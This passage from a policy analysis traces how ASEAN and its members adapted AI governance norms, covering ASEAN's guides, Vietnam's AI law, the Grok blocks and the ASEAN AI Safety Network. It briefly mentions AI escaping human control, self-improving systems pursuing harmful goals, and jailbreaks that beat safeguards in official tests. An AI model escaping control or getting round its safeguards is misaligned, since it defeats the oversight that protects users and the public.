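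The idea of a norm cascade predicts that ASEAN would restore what it had dropped, and the Expanded Guide is an early test of that prediction. In May 2024 the OECD moved human rights into the heading of its second principle. When ASEAN restated its own seven principles eight months later, it did not do the same. It did write of "human values, dignity, and welfare", and dignity is on the OECD's list, but one word is weak evidence of a cascade.

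### Frontier risks left for later

The Expanded Guide has a page on frontier and systemic risks. ASEAN defines frontier risks as those involving the use, controllability and value-alignment of highly advanced generative AI, and describes three concerns:

1. Malicious people could use AI to obtain dangerous information, for instance about biological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks.
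2. AI could become independent of human control. Experts disagree about whether and when this might happen.
3. In the longer term, "agentic, self-improving AI systems" could pursue goals in ways that harm people.

It then covers systemic risks, including lost jobs, threats to privacy, and the energy and water that computing consumes. This is a competent summary of AI safety in the narrow sense, and all ten governments then in ASEAN accepted it. The warning about self-improving machines would have surprised a reader who knew only the 2024 Guide.

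But ASEAN also gave its reasons for not acting yet. It reported a "broad consensus" that current technology could not pose the risk of AI escaping human control, and described frontier and systemic risks as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". Reporting that consensus was reasonable in January 2025, before AI agents came into common use, but the consensus has dated quickly. The second reason was weak even then, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon can be dangerous in the region without being widespread there. People in Jakarta can often use a new American model on the day of its release.

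The text describes larger risks than its recommendations address. In the section on security, ASEAN suggests that guidelines should consider "frontier risks related to security", but its examples are phishing messages and computer code written by AI. In the section on safety and alignment research, it proposes that members share their work, set regional priorities and have any AI safety institutes talk to one another. Up to that point, ASEAN does not recommend that developers test models for dangerous abilities, set a limit on acceptable risk or hold back a model that exceeds it. When it explains its principle of safety, it says that developers or deployers may decide what level of risk is acceptable.

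ASEAN mostly postponed the norm rather than rejecting it. It accepted the concern about frontier risks, telling policymakers to be aware of them and calling for more study, but left out the duties, which was easy when no company in the region was building frontier models. Future drafters can cite the text if they want to go further, but it sets no date or event that would make them reconsider.

### The status of the Responsible AI Roadmap

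The ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap covers 2025 to 2030 and is meant for governments. Cybil Portal's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap* (2025) describes it as step-by-step guidance for deciding what to do first and putting responsible AI into practice. Its priorities include improving the public sector's ability to use AI and strengthening the regional AI industry. ASEAN intended it to fill a gap between the 2024 Guide, which is mainly guidance for companies, and the Expanded Guide, which recommends areas for ASEAN to explore.

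Sources disagree about the status of the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap. Chua and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that ASEAN had neither endorsed nor implemented it. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 5 March 2025 in *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), said in August 2025 that the digital ministers had approved it in January, together with the Expanded Guide (*Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*).

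Kao's account is the most credible, because he heads the secretariat that keeps ASEAN's records and he named both the body and the month. The March date is probably when the Roadmap was published on ASEAN's website. Chua and colleagues may have seen it there without a ministerial statement, or they may have meant that the leaders had not endorsed it. The Roadmap is best treated as a non-binding document that ministers approved, since nobody has shown that the leaders adopted it separately.

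Approval has had some effect on ASEAN's own plans. In October 2025, Weekly Echo's *Malaysia champions ASEAN AI Safety Network for safer, innovative regional AI ecosystem* listed the Roadmap and both guides among the texts that would guide ASEAN AI SAFE. But Chua and colleagues' mid-2025 finding on implementation still stands. The Roadmap also has to outlast the plan it was tied to, the Digital Masterplan 2025. In January 2026, the ministers welcomed a new masterplan for 2026–2030, which is expected to guide updates to national digital strategies, according to Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030*.

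### What the African Union did differently

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy is a useful comparison with ASEAN's guides because most AU members, like many in ASEAN, are developing countries that import AI, value their sovereignty and had little say in the OECD's principles.

Some of ASEAN's changes are therefore not unique to it. The AU's strategy is also non-binding and puts development first. The AU wants more data and AI tools in African languages, much as ASEAN wants benchmarks in Southeast Asian ones, and it expects AI to respect local cultures. These look like the preferences of regions that use technology developed elsewhere, so the ASEAN Way isn't needed to explain them.

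The AU treats human rights differently from ASEAN, listing human rights and dignity among its AI strategy's guiding principles. It also had a stronger local norm to build on, since its members have a binding human rights charter from 1981, with its own commission. In 2021, three years before the strategy, that commission called for a study of AI and human rights. ASEAN's digital ministers, who sit in its economic pillar, produced the Guide using a privacy regulator's advice to business.

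The comparison has limits, because the AU wrote a strategy for governments, where rights naturally come up more, and ASEAN wrote a manual for companies. The AU's language shows that a developing region concerned about sovereignty does not automatically remove human rights from an AI text, though it does not show that the AU's members treat people better. ASEAN alone seems to have chosen a business manual as its first regional text and lost everything that did not fit in one.

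### Does anyone use the guides?

Judged by the five questions for a borrowed norm, the wording of the 2024 Guide shows localization, although much of the adapting happened in Singapore before ASEAN began. The drafters kept the OECD's technical principles, cut human rights, inclusive growth and outside redress, and combined the result with privacy laws and ASEAN's habit of voluntary cooperation. The process also led to the working group, which has a mandate and regular projects. IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft, Google and UNESCO among the group's partners.

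There is little evidence that the Guide changed what organisations do. Its six case studies appeared in the Guide itself, so they describe what organisations were doing before it existed. UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up that predicts hospital bills, credits Singapore's framework for its practices. The accounting firm EY considers its own AI principles "aligned" with ASEAN's, but that doesn't show that ASEAN influenced them. The collection of examples that ASEAN recommended in 2024 would be better evidence if it included organisations that changed something after reading the Guide.

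Organisations do not have to register or report when they adopt the Guide, so even widespread use could be hard to detect. A bank in Manila, for example, might have copied the 39 questions into its procedures without telling anyone. Some of the Guide's effect may also come through governments that use it to write their own rules. *Advancing Responsible AI*, from ASEAN's business council (ASEAN-BAC), describes the region as converging through a shared commitment to responsible AI, "not through identical policies". Almost any set of national policies could meet that standard, which is modest for a text meant to make rules work together across borders.

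The Guide had been out for less than three years by December 2026, so it is too early to call the result decoupling. However, companies could already have changed their practices, because most of the advice needs no new law. ASEAN promised nothing in the Expanded Guide's frontier passage, so there is no promise there for later conduct to break.

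## What have member states done with AI principles at home?

The ASEAN Guide does not change national law, so each government has had to decide what to do with AI principles. Vietnam adapted much of the European Union's AI Act into its own law. Singapore has stayed with voluntary guidance, though its bank supervisors give some of it force. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines are still working on drafts. Brunei is the clearest example of a member that started from the ASEAN Guide.

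### Vietnam's three tiers of risk

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the first comprehensive AI law in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026, less than three months after the National Assembly passed it. The government asked the Ministry of Science and Technology for a draft in late August 2025, and the ministry published one a month later, according to *Vietnam's draft AI law*, an analysis by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

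The law sorts AI systems into three tiers:

- High-risk systems could seriously damage people's lives, health or rights, the public interest or national security. Software that operates on patients through a surgical robot is one example.
- Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot that customers might take for a human clerk would probably qualify.
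- Low-risk systems are all the rest, such as a spam filter.

A provider classifies its own system before launch. If the risk is medium or high, the provider must write up its reasons and notify the science ministry. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep documents and logs, and make sure people can intervene. A conformity assessment then confirms this.

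The government issued a decree on 30 April 2026 detailing how to apply the law. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that only some high-risk systems need a certificate from an outside body, while other providers may assess their own systems. Companies must report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours and other serious incidents within five working days. The online portal for notifying the ministry was not yet running in early June, three months after the law took effect, and the ministry had announced no other way to file.

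### What Vietnam took from Europe and what it left out

Most of the duties that Vietnam's AI law sets for high-risk systems come from the EU AI Act. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) lists the EU's duties as risk management, data governance, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 14 of Vietnam's law covers most of these in nearly the same order, although it has no separate duty on accuracy. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, describes many of the law's concepts as lifted from the EU Act. Le and Do, in *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, call the law a clear case of the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread beyond Europe.

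The ministry's first draft was even closer to the European text than the final law. Several of its strictest provisions disappeared within about ten weeks:

| | EU AI Act | Vietnam's draft, September 2025 | Vietnam's law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Prohibited, high, limited, minimal | Unacceptable, high, medium, low | High, medium, low; a separate article prohibits certain acts |
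| Real-time biometric identification in public | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned without safeguards | Not banned |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all, and more for the most powerful | Duties for all, and more for those with systemic risk | No duties of their own |
| Fines | Up to a share of worldwide revenue | A share of global revenue for serious violations | Left to the government |

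The cut to the rules on general-purpose models matters most for AI safety in the narrow sense. The EU applies its extra duties to models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes. Vietnam's draft would have required developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The final law mentions general-purpose models only as something the state should help build. An American company that offers a frontier model in Vietnam must still mark the images the model generates and report serious incidents, but it does not have to test the model for dangerous abilities.

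It is unclear why the Assembly dropped these duties. Vietnam was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States that autumn and hoped to develop large models itself, which gave it at least two practical reasons to regulate their developers lightly. Sovereignty does not explain the decision well, since the duties would have fallen mainly on foreign companies.

The change on biometric identification is easier to understand, because the ban would have limited the state. The law still requires government agencies to publish impact assessments for high-risk systems, but they may leave out state secrets. It also exempts AI used exclusively for defence, security and ciphers. Because of the word "exclusively", the law covers systems with both military and civilian uses, which settles a question the ASEAN Guide left open.

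### What is Vietnamese about the law

Vietnam's AI law has a chapter on "national AI sovereignty", which has no counterpart in the EU Act. Under this chapter, the state will build computing centres, datasets and language models for Vietnamese and minority languages, and the prime minister will list important applications that must run on national infrastructure. The law also creates a development fund and promises start-ups help with the cost of conformity assessments. *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (Viet Nam News, October 2026) reported that Vietnamese generative AI systems could get legal protection while their makers test them.

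Vietnam's prohibitions are also broader than the EU Act's fairly detailed list of banned practices. Vietnam forbids using AI for anything already illegal, or to create fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. In Le (2026), *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, two lawyers call the breadth intentional and expect it to give local authorities "extensive enforcement powers". A recent case gives reason to worry about how authorities will use those powers. In December 2025, a Vietnamese court sentenced a journalist living in Berlin to 17 years in prison for content against the state, and the indictment cited deepfakes of Communist Party leaders.

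Yet the law also mentions human rights, a phrase that ASEAN left out of its Guide. The phrase appears in the law's principles, its definition of a serious incident and its criteria for classifying risk. If a one-party state can put it in a statute, ASEAN's members could probably have accepted it in 2024. This supports the simpler explanation that the Guide's drafters left it out because they started from Singapore's template. Like ASEAN's Charter, though, the law lists human rights beside principles that may conflict with them, here national interests and national security, without setting an order of priority.

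Vietnam's law protects people harmed by AI more than the Guide does. An organisation using a high-risk system must compensate anyone the system harms, even if it followed all the rules, unless the victim caused the harm deliberately or an emergency caused it. This provision is closer to liability without fault, although an industry expert quoted by Le describes the law's approach to liability as based on fault. The EU Act has no compensation rule of its own, but it gives some affected people a right to an explanation of the decision in their own case, while Vietnam's law offers only a general description of how the system works.

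### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of these duties depend on a list that the prime minister's office issued on 30 June 2026. It names 46 systems, more than half of them in transport, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). The rest are in education, healthcare, banking, court proceedings, and ethnic affairs and religion.

Most entries in *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) apply only when the AI acts without a person's approval. An automated lending system, for example, counts as high-risk if it makes the final decision without a credit officer's approval and the loan is above a threshold set by the central bank. The EU treats assessments of a person's creditworthiness as high-risk whatever the size of the loan. If the woman in Surabaya had applied for her small loan in Hanoi, it might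 well have fallen below the threshold. The lender could also avoid the high-risk category by having an employee approve each decision. That fits the science minister's view that people must make the final decisions in important matters, but an employee who approves hundreds of refusals a day may not be checking any of them.

The list also replaces the draft's ban on biometric identification with conformity checks. A system that identifies people in real time at a transport hub and triggers enforcement without an officer's check is now high-risk, and its provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. A system that infers someone's ethnicity or religion so that officials can apply administrative measures needs an outside certificate. The EU bans the use of biometric data to sort people by race or religion. Vietnam's supervision of such systems is better than ignoring them, but it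 also gives officials a lawful way to use them.

### Deadlines, and the request to postpone them

Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply (until 1 March 2027), or 18 months (until 1 September 2027) in healthcare, education and finance. They may keep running until then unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage.

Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium, which Vietnam did not grant. CCIA (2026) argued that the implementing rules were unfinished and that Vietnam still had to build its capacity for conformity assessments. It also pointed out that the EU and South Korea had given companies more time.

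The missing portal showed that the association had a point. Vietnam had also given new systems no transition period, so a hospital could keep using an old diagnostic program until September 2027, while the maker of a better one had to comply at once. Five American business groups raised this in May in BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026). They asked for 18 to 24 months for new systems and wanted general-purpose AI kept out of the high-risk tier by default. They also warned that burdensome rules could cause "avoidable friction" in trade with the United States.

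The groups got part of what they wanted. Under the June decision, systems launched in the six months after 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, and the list does not include general-purpose models as a category. But the government kept some of the numerical thresholds the groups had opposed, such as one for airports with more than five million passengers a year.

The EU has postponed some of its deadlines because the technical standards are not ready, according to *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026). Companies could have to follow Vietnam's high-risk rules before the European rules on which Vietnam's are based.

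### Did Vietnam bypass ASEAN?

There is strong evidence that Vietnam bypassed ASEAN when it wrote its AI law. The law does not mention ASEAN, and when an official at the science ministry explained the law's models in December 2025, he named the EU, South Korea and Japan. The resemblance between the law's three risk tiers and the three in the ASEAN Guide is probably a coincidence. ASEAN's middle tier covers moderate risk, while Vietnam's covers the risk of people being deceived, which corresponds to the EU's "limited" tier. Vietnam has three tiers because it took the EU's four and moved the top one to another article.

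UNESCO's readiness assessment had little influence on the first draft either. Vietnam launched the assessment report on 27 October 2025 (Dang, 2025), a month after the draft came out.

Although Vietnam's law bypassed ASEAN, it is a fairly good example of localization at the national level, judged by the five questions for a borrowed norm. Vietnam kept the EU's core method of setting duties according to a system's risk before it goes into use. It dropped the parts that would have restrained the police and the largest developers, and adapted the rest to older norms of technological self-reliance and state control over information. The science ministry was the insider proponent. The law's effect on institutions and conduct is harder to judge because most existing systems do not have to comply until 2027.

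*What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, a study on ISEAS's site Fulcrum, reaches a similar view of the text. It describes the foreign models as adapted to domestic priorities and capacity rather than copied unchanged.

Vietnam has since begun to promote its version in the region. Its Ministry of Justice (2026) planned an ASEAN legal forum on AI for that year. The plan listed members' uneven AI rules among the region's difficulties, then presented Vietnam's own law. At the forum, a deputy prime minister called on ASEAN to develop principles for using AI (Viet Nam News, *Deputy PM calls on ASEAN to develop AI use principles*, 2026), although ASEAN had already published seven in its 2024 Guide. The deputy prime minister may have wanted something more specific, or the Guide may have had little influence in Hanoi.

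### Singapore's guidance, and the inspectors behind it

Singapore has no general AI law. Its government has written voluntary frameworks instead, starting with the one that ASEAN copied, and built a testing toolkit called AI Verify. A company can use the toolkit to run technical tests on its own system and document how it manages the system's risks. In January 2026 Singapore added a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval.

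In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses the country's banks, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices. It cannot fine a bank for ignoring them, but Kashyap explains that its inspectors can compare a bank with the published expectations and look more closely at one that falls short. Calling this approach "voluntary" is therefore slightly misleading, since a bank in Singapore that buys a Californian model has a good reason to test it on its own customers and keep the results.

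This may change conduct more than a statute that officials lack the staff to enforce. But it depends on a strong regulator that already visits the companies, and most businesses that use AI do not have one. A recruitment agency in Singapore, for example, can ignore the frameworks at little risk.

### Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines

Malaysia has voluntary guidelines and is preparing a law. Its digital minister told parliament on 5 October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027, to complement the laws that already cover particular sectors.

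Indonesia has chosen two presidential regulations, which do not need a vote in parliament. One sets out a national AI roadmap and the other deals with ethics. Fulcrum forecast that the president would sign them in early 2026, but in September he had still not done so. In the meantime, the banking regulator went ahead with its own AI guidance. In a clear case of grafting, Indonesian officials also present AI ethics in terms of Pancasila, the state's five founding principles.

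Thailand, like Vietnam, started from the EU AI Act, but it has moved much more slowly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) lists two early Thai drafts, one to promote AI and one to regulate businesses that use it. Work began in 2023 and almost stopped for two years. The agency in charge later explained that the draft based on the EU Act needed to suit local circumstances. The revised version lets each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk, on the grounds that a health regulator knows more about hospitals than a central office does. The agency consulted the public in 2025, but in February 2026 it still had no clear date for passing a law.

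Philippine legislators have proposed several AI bills, but none has become a general AI law so far.

| Country | Main instrument | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | AI law | In force since 1 March 2026; most existing systems must comply during 2027 |
| Singapore | Voluntary frameworks and guidance for banks | In use; no general AI law |
| Malaysia | Voluntary guidelines; AI Governance Bill | Bill due in parliament in early 2027 |
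| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations | Unsigned in September 2026 |
| Thailand | Draft AI law | Under revision in February 2026, with no date |
| Philippines | National strategy; bills in Congress | No general AI law |
| Brunei | Voluntary guide | Published in 2025 |
| Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | National strategies | In preparation in February 2026 |
| Timor-Leste | General digital plan | The plan does not mention AI |

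Thailand and Vietnam are a useful comparison for localization theory. Both worked from the EU AI Act and found that it needed changing, but Vietnam finished its law in months, while Thailand's draft is in its fourth year. Fit with local norms cannot explain much of that difference. Vietnam's ruling party had made technology central to its plan to make the country rich by 2045, and it faces no opposition in the National Assembly. Thailand changed prime ministers several times while its draft was waiting.

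### States with little to attach AI rules to

Brunei published its AI guide in 2025 and cited the ASEAN Guide as a key source. With fewer than half a million people and a small civil service, it had good reason to use an existing text. It also issued a data protection law that year.

The same reasoning ought to apply to Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, but they have adopted less. ASEAN tied its Guide to data protection law, and in February 2026 Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had no such law in operation. The Guide advises companies to follow data protection rules, but few exist for a company in Phnom Penh. Laos does have a law on electronic data.

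Timor-Leste has more basic problems, as only about 34 percent of its people used the internet in 2023. That was the lowest share in ASEAN, and Myanmar had the next lowest at 58.5 percent. The four governments have mostly yet to accept or reject AI rules, although their people can already use foreign chatbots.

### Two attempts to compare the region

The widest comparison so far is the study by Chua and colleagues, which the Brookings Institution and AI Safety Asia published in August 2025. They did desk research up to June and held six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with over 1,000 participants and more than 30 panellists, including at least one from each of the eleven countries. They found that every government recognises AI's importance, that most borrow foreign frameworks pragmatically, that national differences complicate regional cooperation, and that poor data, weak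 cybersecurity and a lack of skilled staff are common.

Roundtables are much better for learning what officials worry about than for measuring what governments do. The organisers chose the panellists, and the country profiles cover what those people thought important, as the study acknowledges. The study also became dated quickly. It found governments reluctant to pass broad binding laws on AI, but Vietnam passed one four months after the study was published.

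*Emerging Ethical AI Governance in Southeast Asia through Global and Regional Frameworks* (Smerchuar, 2026) compares Singapore, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand. Smerchuar, a political scientist at the University of Phayao in Thailand, read policy documents from 2019 to 2026 and rated each country on seven principles, including fairness, privacy and human oversight. Singapore was rated strong and Vietnam moderate on all seven. Indonesia and Thailand were rated moderate on transparency, fairness and privacy, and "emerging" on the other four. Smerchuar concludes that the four countries share principles but differ in how far they have put them into practice.

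That conclusion is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. One person assigned them, and the article gives no rule for telling "moderate" from "emerging". Indonesia and Thailand received identical ratings on every measure, even though their plans are rather different. For Vietnam, Smerchuar names the national AI strategy but not the 2025 law, which has detailed duties on accountability and human oversight. The article also recommends that ASEAN create a working group on AI governance, which ASEAN did in 2024.

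The larger problem is that, of the national texts discussed here, only Brunei's clearly took the route Smerchuar describes, from global principles through ASEAN's Guide into national policy. Indonesia published its AI strategy in 2020 and Vietnam in 2021, before the Guide came out in 2024. Singapore's framework also came first, and ASEAN copied from it when writing the Guide.

### What governments did about Grok

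In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day, making them the first countries to block it. The Philippines followed within a week.

None of the three countries had an AI law to use. Indonesia relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online platforms to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI formal notices citing offences under a 1998 communications law, then blocked Grok after deciding that the companies' replies relied too much on users to report abuse. In the Philippines, the cybercrime agency took the lead. The voluntary AI guidelines played no visible part, and each government acted separately.

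All three restored access by early February, after the companies promised or introduced safeguards. The blocks probably helped, but regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also pressing xAI at the time. People could also get around the blocks with widely available software.

Indonesia's communications minister justified the block by calling such images a violation of human rights and dignity. Governments in the region have often resisted that language when others used it to criticize them. They seem more comfortable using it against a foreign company, much as ASEAN found it easier to agree on human trafficking than on political prisoners.

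Content rules let officials act within days, but only after the harm had happened. They did not require xAI to show beforehand that it had tested its image editor for this kind of abuse. Vietnam's AI law, which was not yet in force, might not have required this either. Jeff Nijsse, a lecturer in Hanoi whom Le interviewed, believes that a system able to produce such images would break the law's prohibitions and would need well-tested safeguards before launch. But the law prohibits providing AI for the purpose of deceiving or harming people, and xAI could say that it never had this purpose. Another of Le's interviewees thinks that the user would be responsible for illegal content that was properly labelled. The law more clearly allows the authorities to demand that a company suspend or recall its system after a serious incident.

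## How did ASEAN adapt the idea of an AI safety institute?

The British government opened the first AI safety institute in November 2023. Two years later, ASEAN's leaders agreed to create a regional counterpart, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). They kept the first institutes' research, training and information sharing, but apparently left out testing models before release, the work those institutes are best known for.

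### What the first institutes did

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend. Its jobs were to test advanced models, research their safety, and share what it learned with other governments and researchers. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Neither institute was a regulator, so neither could demand a model from a company or stop its release.

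The institutes therefore needed the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that October, the two institutes tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software engineering. Such tests are valuable because someone other than the developer runs them. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded in most of the American institute's tests of the safeguards.

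This model requires institute staff who understand frontier AI well enough to test it, and companies willing to hand over unreleased products. Both requirements are hard to meet in most of Southeast Asia. Britain hired researchers from leading AI companies, and the United States is home to most of the developers.

### Singapore's place in the international network

In November 2024 the institutes and similar bodies formed an international network in San Francisco. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Singapore was the only member from Southeast Asia. Six months earlier it had named a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute, which was cheaper and quicker than setting up a new one.

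Singapore led a joint exercise in which members of the network tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Mandarin and Kiswahili. The models were openly available, so members needed neither early access nor the developers' permission to test them. They found that both the strength of safeguards and the reliability of automatic graders varied between languages, problems that a developer in California could easily miss.

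### How the institutes lost the word "safety"

AI safety institutes elsewhere had changed by the time ASEAN adopted the idea. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than on bias and free speech. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its voluntary testing agreements, but the Trump administration told it to oppose foreign regulation that might burden American technology companies. In December 2025 the international network of these institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

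ASEAN's leaders adopted the phrase "AI Safety Network" two months before the original network dropped it. They also used "safety" more broadly just as Britain was narrowing its institute's work. The risks in their declaration include misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms, according to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary from CADE, a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy. The region's governments already know these risks, but few have had to deal with a model that can help build a weapon.

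### What the leaders agreed to in October 2025

The leaders adopted the declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its opening repeats, with small changes, a line about AI's "significant potential" and its risks from their 2024 statement with the United States. In 2024, ASEAN was "highlighting" an interest it shared with the United States, but in the declaration it was "reaffirming" that interest as the members' own (ASEAN, 2025).

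ASEAN AI SAFE is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration commits it to respecting national sovereignty. It has no authority over governments or companies. It is meant to support two existing bodies, the digital senior officials and the working group on AI, by gathering expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice. The leaders left the network's operating rules and a "sustainable funding model" to their ministers, and asked Malaysia to prepare a formal proposal.

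Malaysia was the insider proponent. The digital ministers endorsed its project in January 2025, and a Malaysian government centre then carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from MyDIGITAL, the agency that hosts the centre. The centre also belongs to a worldwide group run by the World Economic Forum. This foreign connection did not prevent agreement, perhaps because the project did not require any government to accept criticism. Anwar Ibrahim, whose proposal for "constructive intervention" had failed in 1997, was by then Malaysia's prime minister and ASEAN's chair.

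The table compares the original institutes with the functions in published accounts of the declaration:

| Function | British and American institutes, 2023–2024 | ASEAN AI SAFE | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Tested some frontier models with the developers' consent | Not listed | No |
| Access to developers | Agreements to examine unreleased models | Partnerships with industry, with no mention of access to models | Only as general cooperation |
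| Research | Their own scientists developed tests and studied safeguards | Promotes and coordinates research | Yes, with less emphasis on doing it in-house |
| Standards | Wrote technical guidance and methods of evaluation | Encourages members to align with regional principles and international standards | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Training | A minor task | A central task, because members' skills differ so much | Yes, and it grew |
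| Information sharing | Exchanged methods and results with other governments | Shares knowledge among members and with outside partners | Yes |

The declaration may contain a clause on testing that these accounts overlook. Digital Policy Alert, which keeps a database of digital rules, classifies it under "Design and testing standards" in the entry *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*. But neither CADE nor the Malaysian government mentions testing models, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) doesn't include it in its list of functions. Malaysia in particular had good reason to publicize a power to test models if it had secured one.

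ASEAN's attachment to sovereignty explains why the network is voluntary, but a lack of means better explains the absence of testing. Most members have no one who could run the tests, and a company that shares an unreleased model with two governments may not want to share it with eleven. Sovereignty is a weaker explanation because an office in Kuala Lumpur could test an American chatbot without interfering in any member's affairs. Some governments may also have worried about annoying companies whose data centres they wanted, though there is no direct evidence that this affected the text.

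ASEAN also modeled ASEAN AI SAFE more on the international network of AI safety institutes than on an individual institute. Most members of the international network had an institute, or at least a technical office, before they joined. Singapore was the only ASEAN country with one in that network, so ASEAN AI SAFE has to help create the expertise it is meant to connect. Putting training first is therefore sensible, but ASEAN AI SAFE could spend years on workshops before it examines a model.

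The declaration also adds civil society as a partner, naming it several times together with universities, industry and foreign governments. This is more open than usual for ASEAN. CADE takes the wording to mean that campaign groups will contribute to policy and its implementation. That is possible, but the declaration leaves the operating rules for later. Those rules will determine whether the groups get seats, access to documents or only invitations to conferences.

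### A launch date that kept moving

Malaysia at first expected the secretariat to start work quickly. In the week of the summit, its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told reporters that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur and would coordinate programmes and joint activities. His ministry described the planned secretariat as permanent. It was due to begin work in early 2026, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*.

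The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that the digital ministers endorsed the declaration in Hanoi in January 2026, and that Gobind called this "a significant milestone". The ministers' approval added little authority because the leaders had adopted the declaration three months earlier. The network still needed Malaysia's proposal on how it would operate and who would pay. Gobind's statement, as The Star reports it, confirmed the location but gave no budget, staff numbers or opening date.

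In May 2026 the leaders met in Cebu, in the Philippines. The economic chapter of the chair's statement, which covers digital policy, commends the cybersecurity training centres, the regional computer emergency response team and the new digital masterplan, but does not mention ASEAN AI SAFE (ASEAN (2026)). If the AI network had opened by then, the leaders would probably have welcomed it there.

Work on ASEAN AI SAFE was still unfinished in July, when Kao promised that the network would be formally established "within this year". In the same speech, he called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network. He also described a shared consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans", though none of the network's known functions would help enforce such a limit.

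It is unclear whether the network had opened by early December 2026. Kao's deadline was still a few weeks away, and the office may have begun work without much publicity. Its budget and staff size are also unclear. The lack of a funding figure matters more than the lack of a public opening, because ASEAN's other projects have often waited longest for money and legal formalities.

A delay of a year is short by ASEAN's standards. Its leaders announced a regional centre for public health emergencies in November 2020 and were still awaiting its establishment in May 2026. The 2002 agreement on smoke from forest fires also provided for a coordinating centre, which was still not fully operational by then. Malaysia has offered to host ASEAN AI SAFE but, unlike Singapore with the regional response team on cyberattacks, has not publicly promised to cover the costs.

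### AI at the November 2026 summit

Each year's chair has had its own AI project. Malaysia made ASEAN AI SAFE one of its "Priority Economic Deliverables" for 2025. One of the Philippines' 19 deliverables for 2026 is AI for small businesses, which make up most of the region's companies.

The main Philippine text was to be a leaders' declaration on "AI-Powered MSME Growth" (MSMEs are micro, small and medium enterprises). Kao said that the declaration would come with an action plan and help small firms train staff and prepare for AI through partnerships with private companies. The Philippines also proposed an AI hub to offer these firms tools, advice and shared computing power. The known plans don't conflict with safety, but they focus on getting more firms to use AI rather than on checking the models they use.

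The leaders planned to adopt the declaration in Manila in November, but it is uncertain whether they did. *ASEAN đang định hình tương lai khu vực* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, counted at least 150 documents adopted or approved around the summit, including some on AI. The declaration and a decision on ASEAN AI SAFE could easily have been among them. Xinhua's story on the summit's opening mentions neither, but news agencies rarely list every text a summit approves.

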